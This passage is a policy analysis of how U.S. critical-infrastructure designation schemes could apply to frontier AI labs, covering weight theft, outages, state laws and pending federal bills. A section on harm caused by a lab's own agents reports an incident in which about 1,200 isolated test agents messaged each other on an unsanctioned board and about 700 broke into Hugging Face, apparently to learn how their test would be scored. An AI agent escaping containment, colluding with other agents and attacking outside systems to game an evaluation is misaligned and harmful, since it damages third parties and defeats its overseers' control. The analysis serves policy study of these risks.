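The lease is a bigger problem because the draft puts its security duties on the "owner" of designated infrastructure and does not define the word. If the Secretary designated the data center, the cloud company would have to meet the standards and certify compliance. To reach the lab, the Secretary would have to designate something the lab owns, such as the weights or the software that serves the model. The harm would also have to be catastrophic, and losing the API service would cause that much harm only if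 its customers had no workable substitute.

Langevin's amendment, as filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids the lease problem because it designates companies and counts any system "under an entity's control". It has no exclusion for technology products. It lists factors for the Secretary to weigh but sets no minimum level of harm. The lab would score well on at least one factor, the "capacity to engage in operational collaboration", which a company with a large security team has. The main obstacle would have been the limit of 200 companies, because the Secretary would have had to rank the lab above a power company, bank or hospital supplier that also wanted or deserved the place.

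### NSM-22

The definition in Biden's 2024 memorandum is the easiest of the four to satisfy. It covers organizations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" critical infrastructure, so a lab that rents its infrastructure could still qualify, and it does not exclude products. There would have to be evidence that the lab's disruption or malfunction could cascade nationally. The chatbot probably would not qualify, since losing it would inconvenience people across the country without stopping anything else. The API would qualify if businesses in several sectors had built it into work they could not suspend.

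The defense contracts help the lab qualify because the Pentagon, as the lead agency for the defense industrial base, could nominate it directly. The memorandum also has the Pentagon assess "defense critical infrastructure", which includes privately owned assets essential to sustaining military operations. However, the memorandum's requirements do not cover national security systems that federal agencies own or use. The copy of the model on the classified network is very likely such a system, so an official judging the lab might have to leave it out and consider only the commercial systems on which the military also depends.

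A frontier AI lab may already be on CISA's secret list without knowing it. Of the routes to a listing, the memorandum is the most likely and would change the least for the lab.

### Three events under the same tests

The events a lab could suffer or cause matter as much as the kind of organization it is. The table gives the likely results for three events, assuming officials already accept the API service as critical infrastructure.

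| Event | 2013 order | 2020 staff draft | 2022 amendment | NSM-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service fails for a week | Counts if a cyber incident caused it and the effects are catastrophic | Counts if the damage is catastrophic | Counts | Counts if it spreads to other sectors |
| A foreign state silently copies the weights | Can count if the weights belong to a critical system | Can count, as "unauthorized access" | Counts only at the Secretary's discretion | Does not fit |
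| The lab's own agents harm another company | Points to the victim | Doubtful | Does not fit | "Malfunction" fits, but the lab's test systems are not critical |

### A week-long outage

The tests were written for events like outages, and they differ mainly in which causes they cover. An outage caused by a cooling failure would not count under the 2013 order, which is limited to cybersecurity incidents, but it would count under NSM-22, which covers all hazards. The 2020 draft takes its definition of "damage" from the federal computer crime statute, which covers any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems, so an outage would count as damage.

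Whether the harm is large enough depends on how easily customers could switch to another lab. The hospital software company could perhaps switch within a day if it had tested another lab's model in advance, but otherwise it might take weeks. It would also be competing for capacity with the failed lab's other customers, and the remaining labs may not have enough spare chips to serve a billion more people. An estimate that assumes only one customer is switching would therefore understate the harm.

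If the fault began in the lab's rented data center, the cloud company would be the better one to list, because its failure would stop the lab and many other customers.

### A silent theft of model weights

Each of the four texts mentions national security, but in most of them the phrase describes where the harm falls, and other words limit what can cause it. Under NSM-22, the cause must be "disruption or malfunction", and copying a file is neither, because the service keeps running. The memorandum's definition of hazards includes sabotage, accidents and cyber incidents. A theft could be a cyber incident, but that would not make it a disruption. The national security wording in the 2024 test therefore does not cover theft.

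The 2013 order is more promising than it first appears. The statutory definition concerns the asset, so officials would first ask whether losing it would be debilitating. If so, section 9 covers any cybersecurity incident there with catastrophic effects on national security, which could include a theft. The storage that feeds the API or the military version might meet both tests.

The weights of an unreleased model would not qualify. Nobody outside the lab depends on them, so destroying them would only delay a product and cost the lab money. Yet the model may be the lab's most capable and the one a foreign intelligence service most wants to steal. The order does address unauthorized access when it expands an existing program that shares classified threat data, but its definition does not cover that concern. Its policy section refers to the "reliable functioning" of infrastructure, and a model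 can keep functioning reliably after its weights are stolen.

The staff draft is the only one of the four to name "unauthorized access" as a cause. Copying weights does not impair their integrity or availability, so it is not "damage", but it can still count as unauthorized access. The draft does not define that term, which may leave a gap for insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database he was allowed to use, but for an improper reason, had not violated the computer crime statute's ban on exceeding authorized access. If courts applied the same reasoning to the draft, a bribed engineer who copied weights he was permitted to handle might not be covered.

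The theft would also have to be capable of causing a severe "degradation" of national security capabilities, but copying an American model improves the thief's capabilities without necessarily degrading American ones. The best reply is that he could study the weights to find inputs that make the military's version fail, which would degrade an American capability directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, though contractors were still checking the reports. If that claim is broadly right, a thief could also use such a model to look for weaknesses in hospitals and utilities. The draft requires only that these results could "reasonably" follow.

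The main factor in Langevin's text covers only disruption, but the Secretary could consider "any other factors" and would have to weigh how far working with the company "would benefit national security". A Secretary worried about stolen weights could reasonably count that benefit in favor of listing a lab. The amendment and NSM-22 both list whole companies, so a lab listed because of its API could also get help protecting its weights from theft. Under the 2013 order and the staff draft, officials would identify particular infrastructure, and listing the API would not automatically cover weights that the lab keeps elsewhere.

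### Harm caused by the lab's own agents

The third event has happened. On July 11–13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had likely carried out the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

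In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would be scored. CyberScoop listed models escaping from tests and hacking live systems among the developments behind calls for stronger federal oversight.

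Every version of the tier treats the listed company as a possible victim. Under the 2013 order, officials look for infrastructure where an incident would be catastrophic. If a lab's agents shut down a water utility, that would be a reason to list the utility, not the lab. The 2022 amendment counts disruption to systems under the company's own control, so officials judging the lab would not count the utility's shutdown. Under the staff draft, officials could argue that agents that left their test environment had gained unauthorized access to the lab's own network, but that would strain a phrase meant for intruders.

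The word "malfunction" in NSM-22 fits much better. An agent that attacks a stranger because it is trying to do well on a test has malfunctioned, and the memorandum counts industrial accidents among its hazards. But the malfunctioning system has to be critical infrastructure, and a lab's internal test environment is not something the country needs to keep running. If a lab released the same agents to thousands of businesses and they misbehaved, the memorandum would apply more easily.

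The duties and benefits would fit this event poorly as well:

- **Reporting.** The staff draft requires an owner to report significant incidents affecting its own designated infrastructure. An attack on someone else might never trigger the duty.
- **Incident response.** Langevin's amendment promises priority help when a listed company "experiences" a serious incident. The lab would have the priority, and its victim would have it only if the victim were also listed.
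- **Lawsuits.** The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's liability shield could protect a lab from the company its agents attacked.

The last problem is that the liability shield might protect a lab whose own test started the attack. The shield bars claims for damages "directly caused" by an incident related to a cyber risk that the Department of Homeland Security has identified. Suppose the department had identified runaway agents as such a risk and the lab was in substantial compliance with its standards. The shield has an exception for harm from "additional or intervening" acts by the owner, but the lab's decision to run the test came before the attack and started it, so it was arguably neither. A judge would probably find a way around this, and a lab whose isolation had failed might not have been in compliance. Still, the drafters were thinking of customers suing a company that a hostile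 state had attacked, and they wrote nothing for a company that started the attack itself.

Nuclear regulation is a better model for this danger because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules address both attacks on reactors and the harm reactors could do to people nearby.

### What the tier would offer against state thieves

Labs already guard their secrets for commercial reasons, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that they lack the resources to defend against a hostile state. A 2024 RAND study it cites counted 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights. These include much more than hacking over the internet, so a program built around network security will cover only some of them.

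Intelligence support would probably help a lab most, because American agencies may see signs of a foreign service planning a theft that the lab cannot. The deadlines in Langevin's amendment apply to any "credible threat" to a listed company, whether of disruption or theft. The government would therefore have to warn a lab listed for its API of a plot to steal its weights within five days, or within 24 hours if the threat was imminent. Copying the files could take less time than that. The staff draft might help more in the longer term, since it would have the Director of National Intelligence redirect collection toward threats to designated infrastructure, and agencies are unlikely to find a plot against a lab unless someone has asked them to look for one.

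Some of this does not depend on being listed. Under the White House's 2013 order, agencies must already produce unclassified reports that name a company under threat, and send them to that company.

**Vetting** through security clearances would help only partly. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an engineer than to break through the lab's defenses, and a lab cannot search government files on foreign agents. The nearest benefit is the 2013 order's priority for clearances, which the staff draft omitted. A clearance involves a background investigation, but the government grants clearances to people who need classified information, and an engineer who can copy the weights may not need any. Foreign citizens generally cannot hold clearances, so a lab that recruits around the world could not rely on them to check everyone it needs to vet. Biden's memorandum gives the Justice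 Department, including the FBI, the lead on counterintelligence for critical infrastructure, so the FBI would probably be the lab's most useful contact on this threat.

**Incident support** is more useful for detecting a theft than for recovering from one. Langevin's amendment would encourage listed companies to join continuous monitoring programs, and CyberScoop reports that designation can open access to a federal system of this kind. Such monitoring could interrupt the copying. The staff draft promises help "restoring" infrastructure after destruction or serious disruption, but after a model is stolen, the lab still has its own copy and can't disable the thief's. Federal experts could help establish which model was taken and whom to warn.

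**Performance standards** are the duty with the greatest potential, but the staff draft's version suits frontier labs poorly. It relies on existing industry practices, and because the labs' practices reflect commercial threats, the standards would not narrow the gap in their defenses against states. The draft also adjusts its standards to a company's size and resources, so a small lab with an exceptionally capable model might face a lighter standard than protecting its weights requires.

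The remaining parts of the package are less important against theft.

| Duty or benefit | Use against a state thief |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Useful once the lab notices a theft, but a silent one produces no report |
| Annual certificate | Weak, because the lab vouches for itself |
| Inspections | Useful if the inspectors know how labs store and move weights |
| Continuity plans | Little, because the service never stops |
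| Joint exercises | Useful if they rehearse a theft as well as an outage |
| Reports on suppliers | Some, because they would show who else has access to the rented machines |
| Liability shield | Little, because customers rarely suffer direct harm from a copied model |
| Override of state security laws | None |

The emphasis on disruption shapes the supplier reports. Langevin's amendment would have let the government ask what controls a listed company's suppliers use "to ensure the continued delivery of critical services". For a lab, it would matter more who can open the server racks at its cloud company. The government could still learn some of this through another item, on the security requirements that the lab imposes on its suppliers.

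Most of these duties would not address distillation, because someone copying a model this way uses the API as any customer would. Stronger security for the weights does not prevent it, and no version of the tier requires labs to share information about suspicious accounts with one another.

### What would have to be added

A tier meant to protect labs from theft would need a listing test that covers copying an asset, even if nobody depends on it yet. Otherwise, the government could list a lab for its public service and still have no basis for setting standards on its most valuable unreleased model. The test should also count copying by people with permission to open the file.

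The standards would have to be based on the attacks a capable state can carry out. They would need to cover staff and buildings as well as networks, and to apply to the cloud company wherever a lab rents its facilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on 2025 work by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes attackers who monitor a data center's noise or power use to infer secrets such as encryption keys. A lab that leases space cannot change the walls or wiring to prevent this. The RAND study found that the research needed to build data centers secure against such attacks remained underdeveloped, so some of the standards could not be met today at any price. Congress would have to pay for the research or accept a lower standard for several years.

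A vetting program for people with access to model weights would be new. It would need rules for foreign employees and a way for applicants to challenge a refusal, since a wrong entry in a secret file could end a career. Inspectors would also be hard to find. The 2013 order encourages agencies to bring private experts into government temporarily, which could supply people who understand the labs. Some would be inspecting former or future employers, however.

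To cover harm that the lab causes, the law would also have to require the lab to report when its systems damage or enter anyone else's, and to tell the victim directly. That duty would achieve little unless the lab also had to monitor its tests closely enough to notice. In July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems before OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own agents. Inspectors would need to examine how dangerous tests are isolated before the tests begin. Congress would also have to exclude these cases from any liability shield.

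The government could get part of this through its own purchases, without a new statute. Biden's memorandum tells agencies to build security requirements into procurement and directs the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide contracts, to include rights to audit security. The hypothetical lab sells to the Pentagon, which could make background checks and outside testing conditions of the contract. But a lab could avoid those conditions by declining the work, and a contract for one model would not normally cover how the lab stores the next one.

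## A company-level tier compared with a new sector

Contract terms reach only the labs that want government business. To reach the rest, the government would have to designate them, and it has four plausible ways to do so. Congress could create a company-level tier by statute. CISA could add labs to the list of systemically important entities it already keeps. The President could make AI the seventeenth sector. He could also create that sector and have officials identify its most important companies, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends.

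| | Tier created by Congress | CISA's existing list | New AI sector | Tier inside an AI sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A new statute | NSM-22 and the 2013 order | A presidential memorandum | A memorandum for the sector and the list; a statute for any new duties |
| Speed | Probably years | CISA could add a lab at once | Months or longer, depending on how soon agencies agree on a lead | Slower than a sector alone |
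| Companies caught | Five to ten labs, or up to 200 companies of every kind under the 2022 text | Fewer than 500 of every kind | Labs, data center and cloud companies, chip makers and their suppliers | The whole sector, with a short list inside it |
| Binding duties | Whatever Congress writes | None | Only incident reporting, which will very probably cover the labs anyway | The same, until Congress acts |
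| Government support | Congress can set deadlines and provide money | Priority for existing services | A lead agency, a council and shared warnings | The sector's services, with priority for the short list |
| Dependence on CISA | High, unless Congress gives the work to another agency | Very high | High if CISA leads | Very high if CISA leads |

Adding frontier AI labs to CISA's existing list is the fastest option but would achieve the least. A listed lab would get priority for help from CISA, which is badly understaffed, and would have no new obligations. Listing the labs would take almost no effort or money, so CISA might as well do it, but it is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service.

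Under all four routes, Congress would have to pass a law to impose new security duties on companies that have no security regulator. The case for a new sector therefore has to rest on the help it would bring, while a statutory tier depends more on whether Congress can write a good test for membership.

### Rules for companies or rules for models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should apply to the companies that build the most advanced systems, whatever models they are training. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper. Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

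Their example of the other approach is S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough proxy for how capable and dangerous a model was. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which does better when it has more computing power to work through a question. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and the lab restarts it from a saved copy, a regulator has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice.

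A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public currently relies on developers to find them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any model's properties, and this point matters more for security. A lab might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Rules about models would not address either danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare labs to banks, which the law regulates largely as companies. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does next, but a bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's controls fail.

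Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier. They leave open what the law should require, mentioning options that range from regular disclosures to oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's.

A spending test would avoid two problems with the Solarium Commission's approach. Officials would need only a lab's accounts, and would not have to show what would happen to the country if the lab failed. Financial regulators tried to show this for MetLife but did not satisfy a judge. The test would also cover a lab that has not yet released its best model, giving the government grounds to set standards for guarding that model's weights. But spending is only a proxy, and does not measure how many hospitals depend on a lab or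 how much harm a thief could do with its models.

A lab might try to split its research budget among subsidiaries so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models made by companies well behind the frontier. If that happens, they say, society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

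The spending test would also miss a small lab that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model. Its weights would be worth stealing, but its budget could stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the possibility of such discoveries to argue against compute thresholds, but it counts against a dollar threshold too. A fixed sum can also become too broad, because as budgets grow it will cover companies that are far from the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since companies change more slowly than models. That is probably true, but Congress would still have to let an agency adjust the threshold.

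### The case for a short list of labs

A tier of five to ten companies could work very differently from anything CISA runs today. An inspector could learn how each lab stores and moves its weights. The intelligence agencies could give security clearances to a few dozen people and brief them on the same day. Because every major competitor would hear the same warning, the old worry about favoring one company over its rivals would mostly disappear, at least among the companies on the list.

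The labs also face a different security problem from most critical infrastructure. Most of the standards needed to stop theft by a foreign state would be irrelevant to a water utility. A general tier of 200 companies would need either many sets of standards or one vague set.

A list of developers also spares officials from deciding where the AI sector ends, which a company like Google makes difficult.

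These advantages apply only to a tier written for labs. To put labs on a general list of systemically important companies, officials would still need to estimate how much the public depends on each one, and nobody seems to have done that. But a labs-only tier, with a spending test and standards against theft, would borrow little from critical infrastructure law beyond giving companies government help in return for taking on duties. Congress could pass it as an AI security statute without calling the labs critical infrastructure.

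### What a list of labs would miss

A lab that rents its computing relies on its cloud company's guards, wiring and employees. The cloud company relies on power suppliers, network operators and chip makers. Few of these companies would appear on a list of frontier developers.

According to the American Security Project, data centers have no designation of their own under NSM-22, so no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to them or leading the response to attacks. This somewhat overstates the gap, since the Mercatus Center's early 2024 essay *Critical Risks* places data centers in the information technology sector, which CISA already leads. Still, a data center operator that cannot tell which sector it belongs to may not know which agency to contact.

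An AI sector would give all these companies one lead agency, a common council and a map of the assets they share. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no single company can defend against attacks that span several companies, such as malicious code that spreads through their software. CyberScoop reported that the United States is especially exposed to disruption of the AI supply chain because frontier AI companies and most of their computing are based there.

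Some of this no longer requires a new sector. ANCHOR-CI, CISA's new system of councils, can include industries that span sectors. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, said it also lets CISA quickly call together the relevant companies when a new threat appears. CISA could therefore start an AI council under existing rules. It is less clear whether companies need another council. FDD (2026) warned that many infrastructure operators already attend bodies run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, regional power grid organizations and their own industries, and that extra councils could burden companies that have few staff to spare.

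A council cannot replace a lead agency, though. Naming a lead agency for AI would make it legally responsible for helping AI companies, which is probably the most valuable thing a sector offers data center operators and chip suppliers. A statute creating a tier could name a responsible agency for the labs just as well.

A tier can also reveal weak suppliers without listing them if it requires labs to report which suppliers they depend on, as Langevin's 2022 amendment would have done. But reporting does not oblige a supplier to improve. A large lab might get better security by demanding it in its contract, while a smaller lab that rents from one of the three dominant cloud companies has much less leverage.

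Putting a tier inside a sector deals with both problems. Finance already works this way, but its eight designated clearing firms had regulators who understood them before the designation. In an AI sector, officials would have to decide at about the same time who leads the sector, which companies belong in the tier, and who writes the standards.

### The Mercatus argument for a narrower category

The Mercatus Center essay offers a reason not to apply binding rules to whole sectors. It argues that "nearly anything and everything" already counts as critical infrastructure. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes cosmetics, perfumes and vehicle paint, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos and 2.1 million office buildings. By CISA's own figures, the chemical, commercial facilities and health care sectors account for 25, 20 and 17.4 percent of the economy. Those shares may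 count some businesses twice, but the sectors cover far more than the country's essential systems.

According to the essay, this breadth made sense when the purpose was to share information, because officials wanted to hear from as many industries as possible after September 11. It became a problem when Congress attached regulation to the same categories, as it did with the 2022 incident-reporting law. The essay's main example is a Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that would have regulated AI used in the direct operation of critical infrastructure. Supporters considered the bill restrained, but it would probably have covered a driverless Lyft car because ride-sharing belongs to the transportation sector.

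The Mercatus Center therefore wanted Congress to write the Solarium Commission's narrower tier into law, using criteria that the RAND Corporation had turned into formulas, and to attach any AI rules to that tier. It welcomed CISA's work on its own list but thought a list kept at the agency's discretion would tend to grow.

The essay gives good support for a tier but weak support for putting labs in it, because it is about AI inside power grids and pipelines. A list of systems the country cannot live without might well contain no lab. A statute does not guarantee a short list either. Of the three texts that members of Congress wrote in 2021 and 2022, only Langevin's had a cap.

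Letting officials choose the companies also suits a field that changes this fast. The House adopted Langevin's amendment four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and if Congress had named the companies then, it would probably have left out every frontier lab. A sensible division is for Congress to set the test, the maximum number of companies and their duties, and for officials to apply the test each year.

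The essay's criticism also only slightly weakens the case for a purely voluntary AI sector, because loose boundaries do little harm when members are simply invited to meetings. It is a stronger objection to the binding standards that the August proposal would have Congress add for the whole AI industry.

### Objections to designating labs at all

Designation might entrench the companies that are already ahead, because listed labs would receive classified warnings and perhaps protection from lawsuits while smaller rivals got neither. But a high spending threshold would spare startups the compliance costs, so Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to have the opposite effect. Congress could reduce the listed labs' advantage by letting any lab join if it accepts the same standards, though each volunteer would use some of the government's limited help.

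Listing labs would also stretch the idea of critical infrastructure. The country already depends on its pipelines, but officials would list a lab partly because the country may come to depend on it and partly because of what a thief could do with its models. By the same reasoning, a company that sells custom-made DNA might qualify. There is some precedent for protecting things because of how a thief might misuse them, since CISA's lapsed program for chemical plants covered the theft of dangerous chemicals as well as attacks on the plants. But that program had its own statute, which again suggests that Congress should write a specific law for labs instead of relying on a broad reading of the 2001 definition.

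The objection about money is harder to answer, because a tier or a sector that depends on CISA would add work to an agency that is already short of staff. The government could use other agencies, and has begun to. The June 2026 executive order on AI security gave the central decisions about AI models to the National Security Agency (NSA) and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with CISA in a supporting role. A small tier for labs could follow the same pattern, with the NSA providing warnings. Someone would still have to inspect the labs, and no agency has a team ready for that.

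### The tools already in use

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can hack. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval before release.

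The White House considered a stronger measure after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

A law firm's article on Mondaq notes that the order does not penalize labs for staying out, but that those that do may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity help. Labs are therefore under pressure to join, but a lab that joins shares its model with the government without taking on any duty to guard the weights better.

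A company-level tier could still use the NSA's assessments, which identify the models most worth stealing for hacking, including unreleased ones. Congress could require security standards of any company that holds such a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixed design of this kind, in which a model triggers duties for the whole company, could be a sensible intermediate step. But the assessments are voluntary. If a "covered" label brought inspectors, labs would have a reason to stop requesting assessments, so Congress would have to make them compulsory too.

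On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The signatories form a kind of company-level list, but they joined it by signing, and no court can enforce the accord. An outside auditor could do some of the work that the Solarium draft assigned to federal inspectors if the audit covers the security of model weights.

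States have gone further than the federal government in imposing legal requirements on the labs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares six state bills with European and industry frameworks as they stood in June 2026. California enacted S.B. 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois has since approved S.B. 315. All three require developers of frontier models to write a safety plan, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks, take steps to reduce them, and adopt security measures such as protecting model weights. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped.

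CSIS describes the California and New York laws as requiring labs to disclose "basic due diligence". A lab must have a security plan, but the laws apparently do not specify how strong an attacker the plan must stop. States also cannot offer classified warnings.

The federal government is trying to weaken these laws. A December 2025 order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these moves is a statute. But if a law creating a company-level tier copied the 2020 Solarium draft's override of state security laws, it might cancel the states' rules on protecting model weights before the federal standards were ready.

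The federal government can also act quickly against particular models. CSIS reports that on June 12 the government used an export control directive to block non-U.S. citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive was binding and required no critical infrastructure designation. But a ban on foreign users does little to stop a spy who breaks into the lab or recruits one of its American employees.

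### What a tier would add

A tier would add little to public disclosure, which the state laws cover, or to testing before release, which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

Its main contribution would be a required level of security against foreign states, checked by inspectors. None of the existing tools provides that. A statute could also give the labs a right to timely warnings, with deadlines like those in Langevin's amendment, and put one agency in charge of the government's relationship with them. Today the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and the Commerce Department each have a part, and a lab that suspects a theft could reasonably call any of them or the FBI.

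A statute would also last longer than the June order, the accord and the testing agreements, which all depend on the current administration and the labs' continued goodwill. A lab can leave them when its commercial interests change, perhaps just when it has a model worth stealing.

An AI sector would add much less for the labs themselves than a company-level tier would. It would help most with the companies around the labs, and a President could create one while Congress was still debating a tier.

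### The defense bill and the FRONTIER Act

The annual defense bill is again the most likely vehicle for a small provision on the labs' security. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal year 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI measures lawmakers pushed to add in November were about chip exports to China. The main one would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips there.

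An amendment from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, has wording that fits the labs' problems better than that of any Solarium-style text. Printed in the Congressional Record on July 13, it would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith about AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's release after giving the Attorney General written notice. Its definition of "unauthorized access" includes copying model weights, systematically querying a model to distill it, and tampering with training data. The risks it lists include AI that escapes its operators' control.

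The amendment would let labs warn one another about suspicious accounts, which no version of the tier provided for. But it would not require them to, and it does not include a list of companies, a security standard or a promise of government help. A lab that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith. The amendment was one of more than a hundred that senators filed that day, and its appearance in the record shows only that the two senators submitted it.

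A provision can be left out of the final bill even if the president supports it. The previous year's compromise text was more than 3,000 pages long but did not include the override of state AI laws that Trump wanted, MeriTalk reported.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main House bill on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which is the kind of threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticized. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative,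 pushed for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stronger state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Congress could attach security standards and intelligence support to a law like this more easily than it could revive the Solarium tier, because the bill already singles out the developers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Trahan plans to add them.

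Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Their party favored mandatory duties when Congress last debated a tier, though Trump could still veto a bill. Any bill that has not passed by January expires with the current Congress, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.
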